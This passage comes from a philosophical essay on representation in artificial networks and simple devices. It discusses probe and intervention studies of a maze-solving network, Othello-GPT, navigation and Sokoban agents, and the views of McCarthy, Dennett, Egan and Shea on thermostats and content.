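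Now suppose the network has a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 only when the first switch alone is up and is not connected to the light. A probe can read the position of the switches from h₃ whenever it is 1, but the unit does nothing, like a spare metal strip on the wall. Trained networks may contain similar states. Baker and colleagues cite a network that learned only to sort images into categories. Linear probes could read an object's pose from the network's middle layers, though not from its input or output layers. The probes do not show whether the network used the pose for anything. A probe alone shows only that a state covaries with something in a form that is easy to read, and covariation was not enough to make the strip a representation.

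An intervention changes activations while the network is running. If a state represents some feature and the network uses that state, changing it should affect the output as a change in the feature would. Setting h₃ to 1 does not affect the light. But when both switches are up, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. If an experimenter changes these values to 1 and 0, the values they have when only one switch is up, the light comes on, although neither switch has moved.

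Copying activations from a different input in this way is called resampling. Its advantage is that the copied values occur together in normal use. If the experimenter had changed only h₂, from 1 to 0, the output would have been 2, which no position of the switches produces. Editing activations by hand can put a network into states it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works.

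### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network by rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied what the network did when the cheese was elsewhere. Sometimes it went to the cheese, and sometimes it went to the top-right corner instead.

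In training, a network could have done fairly well by heading for the corner and hardly using the sight of the cheese. Moving the cheese shows how much this network relied on that shallow rule. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. This distance would not affect an agent that chose by working out routes, since cheese two squares away can be a long walk if it is behind a wall. The network seems to go more often to cheese that looks near.

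The network keeps track of where the cheese is. The 32,768 activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with activations from other mazes. This changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the replacements came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

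The comparison between the two figures matters more than either alone. The 11% shows that either the channels also carry something besides the cheese's location or any resampling disturbs the network a little. The channels may have worked not only in the 40% of mazes but also in the other 60%, because two locations down the same corridor require the same turn.

Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by changing a single activation. When they set one value in channel 55 to +5.5, the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

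Mini and colleagues say the channels they found represent the network's goal. But the channels might only indicate where the cheese is, while the rest of the network steers toward it. Editing channel 55 may redirect the network by making it respond to cheese that isn't there, much as moving a lamp redirects a Braitenberg vehicle.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They measured how activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, and subtracted this difference while the network ran. The network became much less likely to go to the cheese, and often acted as if the cheese were not there. If the difference had encoded how strongly the network was pursuing cheese, adding it should have made the network more likely to go to the cheese, but it did not.

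The channels could still be directive by Ward's criterion. The same activation can lead the network left in one maze and up in another to reach the same place, and a small shift in the activation should shift the destination a little. The channels may therefore be pushmi-pullyu states that mean both "the cheese is here" and "go here". The network always treats cheese as something to approach, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer either the descriptive or the directive reading. The descriptive reading would be better if the network sometimes had to avoid the cheese and used the same channels for both tasks.

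### A board that the network never saw

The maze network's input shows the cheese, but Othello-GPT's input is only a list of moves, without the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this language model on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network was trained to predict the next move without being given the rules or told that the labels B4 and C4 stand for neighbouring squares.

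After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen. The untrained network made illegal predictions 93.29% of the time. To check that the trained network had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began at C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, yet the copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

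They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, did much better than a linear one. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

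The network in the random-weights row has learned nothing about Othello, but a probe can correctly predict the state of about three quarters of the squares from it, because some information about the moves survives random processing. Always guessing "empty" would be right only 53% of the time. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a comparison to the same probe's accuracy on an untrained network.

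The nonlinear probe could also be working out part of the board itself. Richens and colleagues point out that when researchers train a probe on labelled examples, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. The results from the random network partly address this worry, because the nonlinear probe hardly improved on the linear one there. If it could work out the board from any traces of the moves, it should have done well on both networks.

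*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) gave a better answer, using the weights of the network trained on random games. Linear probes succeeded when they were trained to detect discs belonging to the player about to move, rather than black discs. Whether a disc is black depends on whose it is and whose turn it is, just as the staircase light depends on two switches. So a linear probe for black could fail even though the network encoded the board in a simple way, and a failed probe may only mean that the experimenter looked for the wrong feature.

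Li and colleagues also intervened on the board state. They chose a square, such as E6, and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc there as black instead of white. They had to repeat this in later layers, which still received information about the original board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and concluded that the edited state could control the network's output, at least in some situations.

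The correct response to such an edit depends on the other discs on the board. Suppose that B4 is black, C4 and D4 are white, E4 is empty, and it is black's turn. If we consider only this row, E4 is a legal move because it traps the two white discs. If D4 turns black, E4 no longer traps anything and becomes illegal. But if B4 had been empty, E4 would have been illegal whether D4 was white or black. A network that responds correctly across many positions must therefore combine the states of several squares.

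This largely meets the higher standard that Krakauer and Ramsey propose, which considers how later computations use a state. In the pupil reflex, the effect of the signal from the eye depends little on what else it is combined with. An edited square in Othello-GPT can affect moves as the rules require only if the network combines it with what it has stored about other squares.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' states to the board with an unsupervised method, and find that the models learned similar features. This makes it less likely that the board state was a peculiarity of one network or one probe. Similar features are evidence of what the states encode, but they don't show what the models do with that information.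 Baker and colleagues describe a test of use in which activations from one model are fed into the later layers of another. If the second model still performs well, the two have compatible representations.

### Maps and plans in memory

Othello-GPT receives the whole list of moves each time it makes a prediction, so it doesn't need to remember anything between predictions. Other networks carry activity over from one input to the next, and that activity may represent something that is no longer in the input.

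*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes simulated agents that could sense only their own movement. Each had to reach a point given by its distance and direction from the start. The researchers gave the agents' networks no special parts for mapping, so any map had to develop in memory during training. The agents reached the target about 95% of the time in unfamiliar buildings, and their memory drew on about the last 1,000 steps.

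The blind agents' sense of movement resembles the desert ant's, but a running total like the ant's would not be enough indoors. Suppose the target is 10 metres east and a wall blocks the way after 4 metres. An agent with only this total would keep pushing east. The blind agents followed walls, detected collisions and took shortcuts. The researchers also found maps of the surroundings in the agents' memories, although these left out exploratory detours.

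Decoding a map from the agents' memory is a form of probing, so it doesn't by itself show that the agents used the map to navigate. Their shortcuts are some evidence that they did, because an agent needs information about where it has been to take one. Similar evidence led Tolman to propose that rats have cognitive maps. If moving a wall in an agent's memory changed its route, that would be more direct evidence that the agent used that part of the map.

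Unlike a map, which shows how things are, a plan concerns what the agent will do. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. Such irreversible mistakes are common in the game, and Kirsh says Brooks's approach can't handle them.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards alone, with no built-in model of the game or search program. Using probes, the researchers found two features of each square in the network's activations: the direction from which the agent would later step onto the square, and the direction in which it would later push a box off it. They could watch a plan form inside the network, and when they changed the plan, the agent acted differently. They say the process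 resembles a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

The intervention is essential because a simple enough agent's later moves are easy to predict from its present state, even if it has no plan. The position of a clockwork toy's gears, for example, predicts its next ten turns. The network's ability to benefit from extra time to compute before it moved is further evidence of planning. One would expect this ability if the network were working out what to do, and the ability appeared in training at about the same time as the plans.

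Richens and colleagues use "world model" in a predictive sense, which they distinguish from a representation of the current state, such as the position on an Othello board. The Sokoban network is also closer than Othello-GPT to having a world model in this sense, because a plan for a box involves the effects of pushing it. But probes for future pushes don't recover the rules of the game from the network, so they don't show how general its predictions are.

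### What a successful edit proves

Interventions rule out idle states, such as h₃ in the staircase network, but not necessarily states that are only causal mediators. Pushing a gun's firing pin forward fires the gun, just as pressing the trigger does, so the pin passes the test, although Ramsey's point was that it only relays a push. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, report Drayson's more general argument that whether a scientist is manipulating a representation depends on the scientist's theory of representation. The experiment shows only that changing the state has certain effects.

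Some effects are still better evidence of representation than others. The pin has the same single effect whatever else is happening in the gun. Editing the maze network's channels can lead to different moves in different mazes, all towards the same place, and editing the Othello board has effects that depend on the other squares. A mediator theorist could describe each effect as a causal chain, but would need to mention the cheese's location or the board to explain what the chains have in common.

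Richens and colleagues raise another difficulty in a footnote. Researchers usually accept an edit as evidence of a world model if the agent then behaves consistently, as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that this requirement amounts to assuming that the agent acts competently under such changes. According to an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, an agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must already have a causal model of it. So using consistent behaviour to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning.

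The objection would be decisive if experimenters took the consistent behaviour for granted, but those who studied the maze network did not. Mini and colleagues predicted what their edits would do, and some of the predictions failed. Although a successful prediction would imply the conclusion, that alone does not make the reasoning circular, because the prediction could have failed.

The objection is stronger when an edit doesn't change the network's behavior. Suppose an experimenter edits the maze network's activations to place the cheese in a side passage, and the network moves past it. The edited state may not represent the cheese, or it may represent it without steering the network toward it. The second explanation is plausible because the network also fails to reach real cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes. The failure is evidence against a representation only if the experimenter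 assumes that the network would have acted on one.

Richens and colleagues' method recovers a model from an agent's choices, so it doesn't require access to the activations. But an agent may know a good deal about its environment and still plan badly, in which case its choices may reveal less than a probe would. Even when nobody can edit an agent's inner states, its choices can show which features it relies on. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which frogs attacked cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of worms just as they attacked real worms. This suggests that the frogs were responding only to features that the cutouts and the worms shared. Moving the cheese similarly exposed the maze network's habit of going to the corner.

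### Usable or used

Some of the disagreement about networks comes from using the word "representation" for different findings. Baker and colleagues sort the word's uses in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the first level, a representation is any state that carries information, so every layer of a network represents the network's input. The second level requires the information to be relevant to some goal or in a form the system could use. The third requires the system to actually use it. Linear probes provide evidence for the second level, and interventions provide evidence for the third.

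Baker and colleagues do not think the third level is best for every purpose. An engineer who wants to retrain an image network for a new task only needs the network to contain the right information in a usable form, even if it has never used that information before. But having information in a usable form may not help as much as researchers hope. They have tried to train "disentangled" networks, which keep features such as shape and colour separate, hoping that a network that had learned about red squares and blue circles would cope with blue squares. A study that Baker and colleagues cite found that more disentanglement did not necessarily help with new combinations.

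At a neuroscience conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster to mark how they thought about representations and how they used the term in their papers. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that researchers who report only a probe may believe that the network uses what the probe found.

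According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary of their 2026 paper, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and scientific modelling, in its semantic content, its capacity for misrepresentation and its use. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that researchers sometimes shift from using "representation" in an engineering sense, for an internal encoding that helps a network learn, to using it for mental representation. Its main example is the "Platonic" hypothesis, which holds that different AI models come to have similar representations because reality has a single structure.

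In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) concludes that the states researchers find in artificial networks are representations in the philosophical sense, like those in brains. Yetman argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models, so memorisation and table lookup cannot fully explain it.

Poth and Schuster's claim is convincing for the first of Baker and colleagues' levels. If any function of the input represents it, a layer of a network can't misrepresent its input, and the layer needn't affect what the network does. But the claim is about a concept, and a particular state in a network may meet stricter conditions than the concept requires. The maze network's channels affect what it does, and they can lead it to a place where there is no cheese, as if the cheese were there. Baker and colleagues would count this as misrepresentation at their third level.

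Ordinary mistakes are harder to identify than ones that an experimenter creates. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, argues that most work in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, does not address this problem. In Othello-GPT, for example, the best probe is wrong about 1.7% of squares, or roughly one on each board. When it reports a black disc where there is a white one, either the network represents the board incorrectly or the probe has misread the network. To find out which, an experimenter could collect positions in which the probe's mistake would make an illegal move legal, and check whether the network favours that move. If it does, the mistake is probably the network's.

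Even then, it would be unclear what the network was mistaken about. A program generated the random games as lists of moves, and nobody played them on a board. The network was trained only to predict the next move correctly, and on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, a function of that kind concerns only the text. So the state that the probe reads as a black disc on E6 might represent a disc on a board, or only a fact about how the list of moves can continue. Editing the state doesn't settle the question, because we would expect the same changes in the network's moves either way.

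## Is there a fact about whether a thermostat represents?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that whether a thermostat represents the cold depends on how useful that description is, how well it predicts the thermostat's behavior, or what someone wants to explain. So they think no further discovery could settle whether a state in Othello-GPT is about a disc.

### Three beliefs and a stuck valve

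In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) considered a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

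McCarthy called an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it does about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. He admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, so he claimed only a modest benefit there. The benefit is greater when we know little about a machine's structure. It can also be large when we have a program's complete listing but can't observe its current state, or when simulating the program would take a billion times too long.

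McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs to a machine had to meet certain conditions. The beliefs should be consistent, change sensibly as new observations come in, and explain the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. There should be no more beliefs than this explanation requires, which is why a stone gets none. McCarthy compared finding such beliefs to solving a cryptogram. The solver can't prove that a solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short.

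A thermostat, like a very short message, can be interpreted in more than one way. McCarthy mentions another ascription, in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it isn't clear which ascription is better. He would ascribe beliefs about the actual temperature if he wanted to allow for errors in the thermometer.

His best example of a useful ascription comes from his own house, which had several thermostats and a central supply of hot water. When it got too hot upstairs, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the room was cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. In fact a controller had "tried" to shut off the flow but "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. A plumber could have found the same three possible faults from a wiring diagram. But the distinction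 between a false belief and a failed action applies to any thermostat, however it measures temperature.

### A thermostat with eyes and ears

Daniel Dennett went further than McCarthy. In the strategy he calls the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense.

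A lectern seems to be a counterexample, because it stays put, as it should if it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the strategy gave us no new predictive power.

Dennett argues that people would be believers even to observers who could predict their behavior from physics alone. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. They would still miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

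The stance can predict what a plain thermostat will do, but the predictions hardly depend on what the beliefs it attributes to the thermostat are about. The same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett therefore says that the thermostat believes, at most, that something is too much one way or the other. He then imagines giving it more ways to learn about the room and more ways to act. The table shows a version of his example, with each row adding to the one above.

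| What the device has | Where it would still do its job |
|---|---|
| One sensor and one switch | A room, a railway carriage, a fish tank, a water tank or a train's speed control |
| An eye that recognises shivering people | A room or a railway carriage |
| The information that it is always in Winnipeg, where December is cold | A room in Winnipeg |
| The ability to order boiler fuel and check the draught-proofing | A room in Winnipeg with a boiler and draughty windows |

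The fewer places there are where the device would work, the fewer things its states could be about. The number of places never falls to one, because the device would work just as well in an exact copy of the house. Dennett says the device's beliefs are about this boiler because the device is connected to it, and that the same is true of a person's beliefs about the boiler in the cellar.

A door key may fit only one lock in thousands, but nobody thinks it has beliefs about that lock. Dennett's account requires the fit to work both ways, so it can exclude the key. Each state of the enriched thermostat suits only certain surroundings, and if the surroundings change, the thermostat's state changes to suit them. A key stays the same whatever lock we put it in.

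Dennett says there is "no magic moment" in this series when a device first has a real inner representation. The plain thermostat has a minimal one and the later versions have richer ones. None of the additions in the table requires the device to learn, so on his view a device that follows a fixed rule can have beliefs.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett suggests a reason not to attribute beliefs to a plain thermostat. Predicting that a dog will go after a rabbit *somehow* is useful even if each chase has its own mechanical explanation. The thermostat does the same thing by the same mechanism every time, so attributing beliefs to it unifies no cases that the mechanism doesn't already unify. This reason weakens as the device gains more ways to learn and act.

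### Real computation, optional content

For Dennett, the relevant facts are about patterns in behaviour. The philosopher Frances Egan looks inside the system instead, and argues that it really does perform computations but that its states have no content of their own. Orlandi (2026), reviewing Egan's 2025 book in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes her view as an alternative both to realism and to treating representations as fictions.

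An electronic thermostat might subtract the room's temperature from its set point. We can pair its voltages with numbers so that whenever the inputs correspond to 20 and 17, the output corresponds to 3. On the account in Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, this pairing describes how causes are organised in the circuit. A complete theory would also describe the steps of the computation, the parts that carry it out and the circuit's normal surroundings, where the voltage for 17 usually occurs when the room is at 17°. Together these facts explain why the thermostat works.

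For Egan, the claim that the voltage *represents* the room's temperature is a gloss, an informal description that serves the theorist's purposes. One purpose is to classify the circuit's operations as accurate or mistaken. If a radiator heats the sensor, the circuit still subtracts as usual, but we call the result wrong because we are interested in the room's temperature.

Egan similarly says that a theorist can read the frog's signal as "fly" when studying the frog's place in its environment, as "food" when studying how it survives, and as "small dark moving thing" when studying how it catches prey. If she is right, Millikan and Neander are not disagreeing about a fact that biology could reveal.

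A reader of Egan's summary objected that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is already an interpretation and determines which correlations the theorist looks for. Egan accepts that scientists describe the abilities they set out to explain in such terms, but denies that their explanations must use those terms too. That answer seems right for the thermostat. We want to know how it keeps a room at the right temperature, and we can explain this using only voltages, switches and heat.

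The computation is less clearly free of interpretation. A circuit might turn on a heater by outputting a high voltage only when two input voltages are high, one indicating that the room is cold and the other that someone is home. This circuit computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, but OR if low voltage stands for 1, because the output is low if either input is low. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, says that Egan has yet to explain how she would deal with cases where what a system computes is indeterminate. The indeterminacy matters little in this example, since each description translates into the other and both make the same predictions.

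### Same behaviour, different faults

Realists hold that a state's content does not come solely from the people who interpret it. One of their replies is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, as with Block's conversation machine, and that we can predict what will happen when something breaks only by knowing how the system is organised inside.

The three heaters whose rules are different forms of the same equation illustrate this. Suppose it is 0° outside and the amplifier that multiplies by 0.4 in each heater weakens, so that it multiplies by 0.2.

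| Heater's rule | Room temperature before the fault | Room temperature after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4(20 − T) | 16° | 13.3° |
| 8 − 0.4T | 16° | 26.7° |
| 0.4(16 − T) + 1.6 | 16° | 16° |

The same fault makes one room colder and another much hotter, and leaves the third unchanged. Nobody could have predicted this from the heaters' earlier behaviour, no matter how well the intentional stance had worked until then.

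Dennett can accept this. He says that the intentional stance often fails when a system is damaged, just as nobody can draw the wiring diagram of a half-melted amplifier, and that we then have to use what we know about the system's design or physics. He also separates two empirical claims, that there is a pattern in behaviour and that there is a matching pattern in the brain, and regards only the first as beyond doubt. But then an engineer needs to know much more than whether something is a believer. A contributor to the forum discussion *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* argues similarly that our model of an agent should mirror the causes of its behaviour as closely as possible if we want predictions to hold in new situations.

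Egan can accept the example too, because the predictions follow from the rules inside the heaters, whether or not the 20 in the first rule represents a desired temperature. So the reply supports realism about inner organisation much more than realism about content. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends realism about content, the stronger view, arguing that in certain circumstances content is part of a neuroscientific theory and not just a gloss. But Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* that even Nicholas Shea's realist theory needs pragmatic choices to settle what a state represents.

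### One agent or two devices?

Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance ascribes beliefs and goals to a system together, to explain a whole pattern of behaviour, so they have to fit one another reasonably well. Realists usually decide whether a system contains one representation without considering what else it represents. Shea (2026) argues in *Representation and Agency* that realists should borrow from Dennett here, and call a system an agent only if its representations have some coherence and it has mechanisms that maintain that coherence. A person at a buffet, for example, has to weigh food against the good opinion of friends in a fairly stable way, or each action will undo the last. Shea takes no side on whether realism is better than Dennett's approach.

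The requirement matters even for simple regulators. Suppose a room has a heater that runs below 20° and a separate cooler that runs above 18°. At 19° both run and work against each other. Each device's set point may represent a goal for that device. But if we treat the two devices as one agent and ascribe both goals to it, its behaviour becomes self-defeating.

An engineer could add a switch that stops the cooler whenever the heater is on. In warm weather the cooler would then bring the room down only to 20°, because the heater would take over below that. The whole system would behave as though its goal were 20°, even though the cooler's dial was still set to 18°. The switch is a very simple coherence mechanism that follows a fixed rule. Shea holds that agency comes in degrees, and in those terms the switch would make the system only slightly more of an agent, because it doesn't weigh one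 goal against the other as the person at the buffet does.

### What scientists mean by "represent"

Philosophers often appeal to how scientists use the word "representation". In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) tested that use with a survey completed by 736 people. After exclusions, they analysed the answers of neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. A large majority in each group said that cognition involves representations.

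Participants read four short stories in which a part of the brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a scale from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"). Three implied that the response stood for something: it *represented* the faces, *was about* them or *identified* them. Two were causal: the brain *responded to* the faces or *processed* them. The sixth was that it *carried information* about them.

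The scientists tended to accept the causal and informational descriptions. For "represents", their average answer in the first story was "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement.

Favela and Machery also varied details that philosophers consider important. It made no significant difference whether the response came from a single neuron or a whole brain area. Psychologists were more willing to say that an area represented faces when it responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses, but the effect on neuroscientists was not statistically significant. Telling participants that a larger network used the response had no detectable effect on their willingness to say "represents". When an area that normally responded to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and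 psychologists on average declined to call this an error or a misrepresentation.

The last two results make it harder to cite scientific usage in support of a theory based on use and error. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept may be too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as smoke. But a careful scientist with a precise concept might also choose the middle of the scale if a short story left out the evidence she needed. Richmond's commentary on the survey (2023) makes a different objection, that a concept can have a legitimate role in science without neatly dividing brain activity into what represents and what doesn't.

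Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* illustrates such a role with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical relationships. Researchers understand one of its parts, a pin in a slot, by treating it as representing an irregularity in the moon's motion. This helps them choose a mathematical model to try and match its parts to parts of the device, whether or not the pin really represents the moon.

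Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa go further and defend the vagueness itself. They argue in a 2026 paper, as Sprevak and Fallon report, that an unclear concept leaves neuroscientists a range of options for building theories, which matters while nobody knows what will explain cognition. Favela and Machery themselves point out that research on genes and viruses advanced without settled definitions, which gives this argument some support.

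Vagueness does more harm when scientists report results. Some brain areas that control movement become active when people think about certain concepts. Researchers disagree about whether this activity is part of the concept or a side effect, and Favela and Machery doubt that researchers can settle this without saying more precisely what a representation is. A scientist can keep an open mind about which notion of representation will prove useful and still say which one a particular experiment tested.

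### What agreement on words would leave open

Some disputes would end if everyone agreed to say "indicates" for covariation, "signals" for a state whose function is to guide a response, and "stands in" for a state that a system uses in place of something absent. Ganson and Ramsey could both say that the pupil reflex contains a signal and that nothing in it stands in for anything absent. Nobody would need to ask whether McCarthy's thermostat really believes that the room is cold, since he claimed only that the description carries the right information.

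Disagreements about mechanisms would remain, and experiments can settle many of them. We would still need to find out whether the blind navigation agents use the maps that researchers decode from their memories, and whether the CoinRun agent is steering towards a place or only running right. Researchers can get evidence on both questions by changing an inner state and checking their predictions of the result, even if we disagree about calling that state a representation.

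The dispute about the frog would continue in a narrower form. Everyone could agree on the facts about its eyes, diet and evolution, but Neander would say that those facts make one reading of the signal correct, while Egan would say that the choice of reading depends on what we want to explain. They would disagree about whether a state's history can set a standard of correctness that interpreters must follow, and another recording from the frog's brain would not settle that.

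It would also remain unclear how much the broader categories explain. One could meet Schulte's challenge to Artiga with a generalisation that held for a frog's signal, a hormone and a belief, and helped to predict a fourth case, but not just by introducing a new word.
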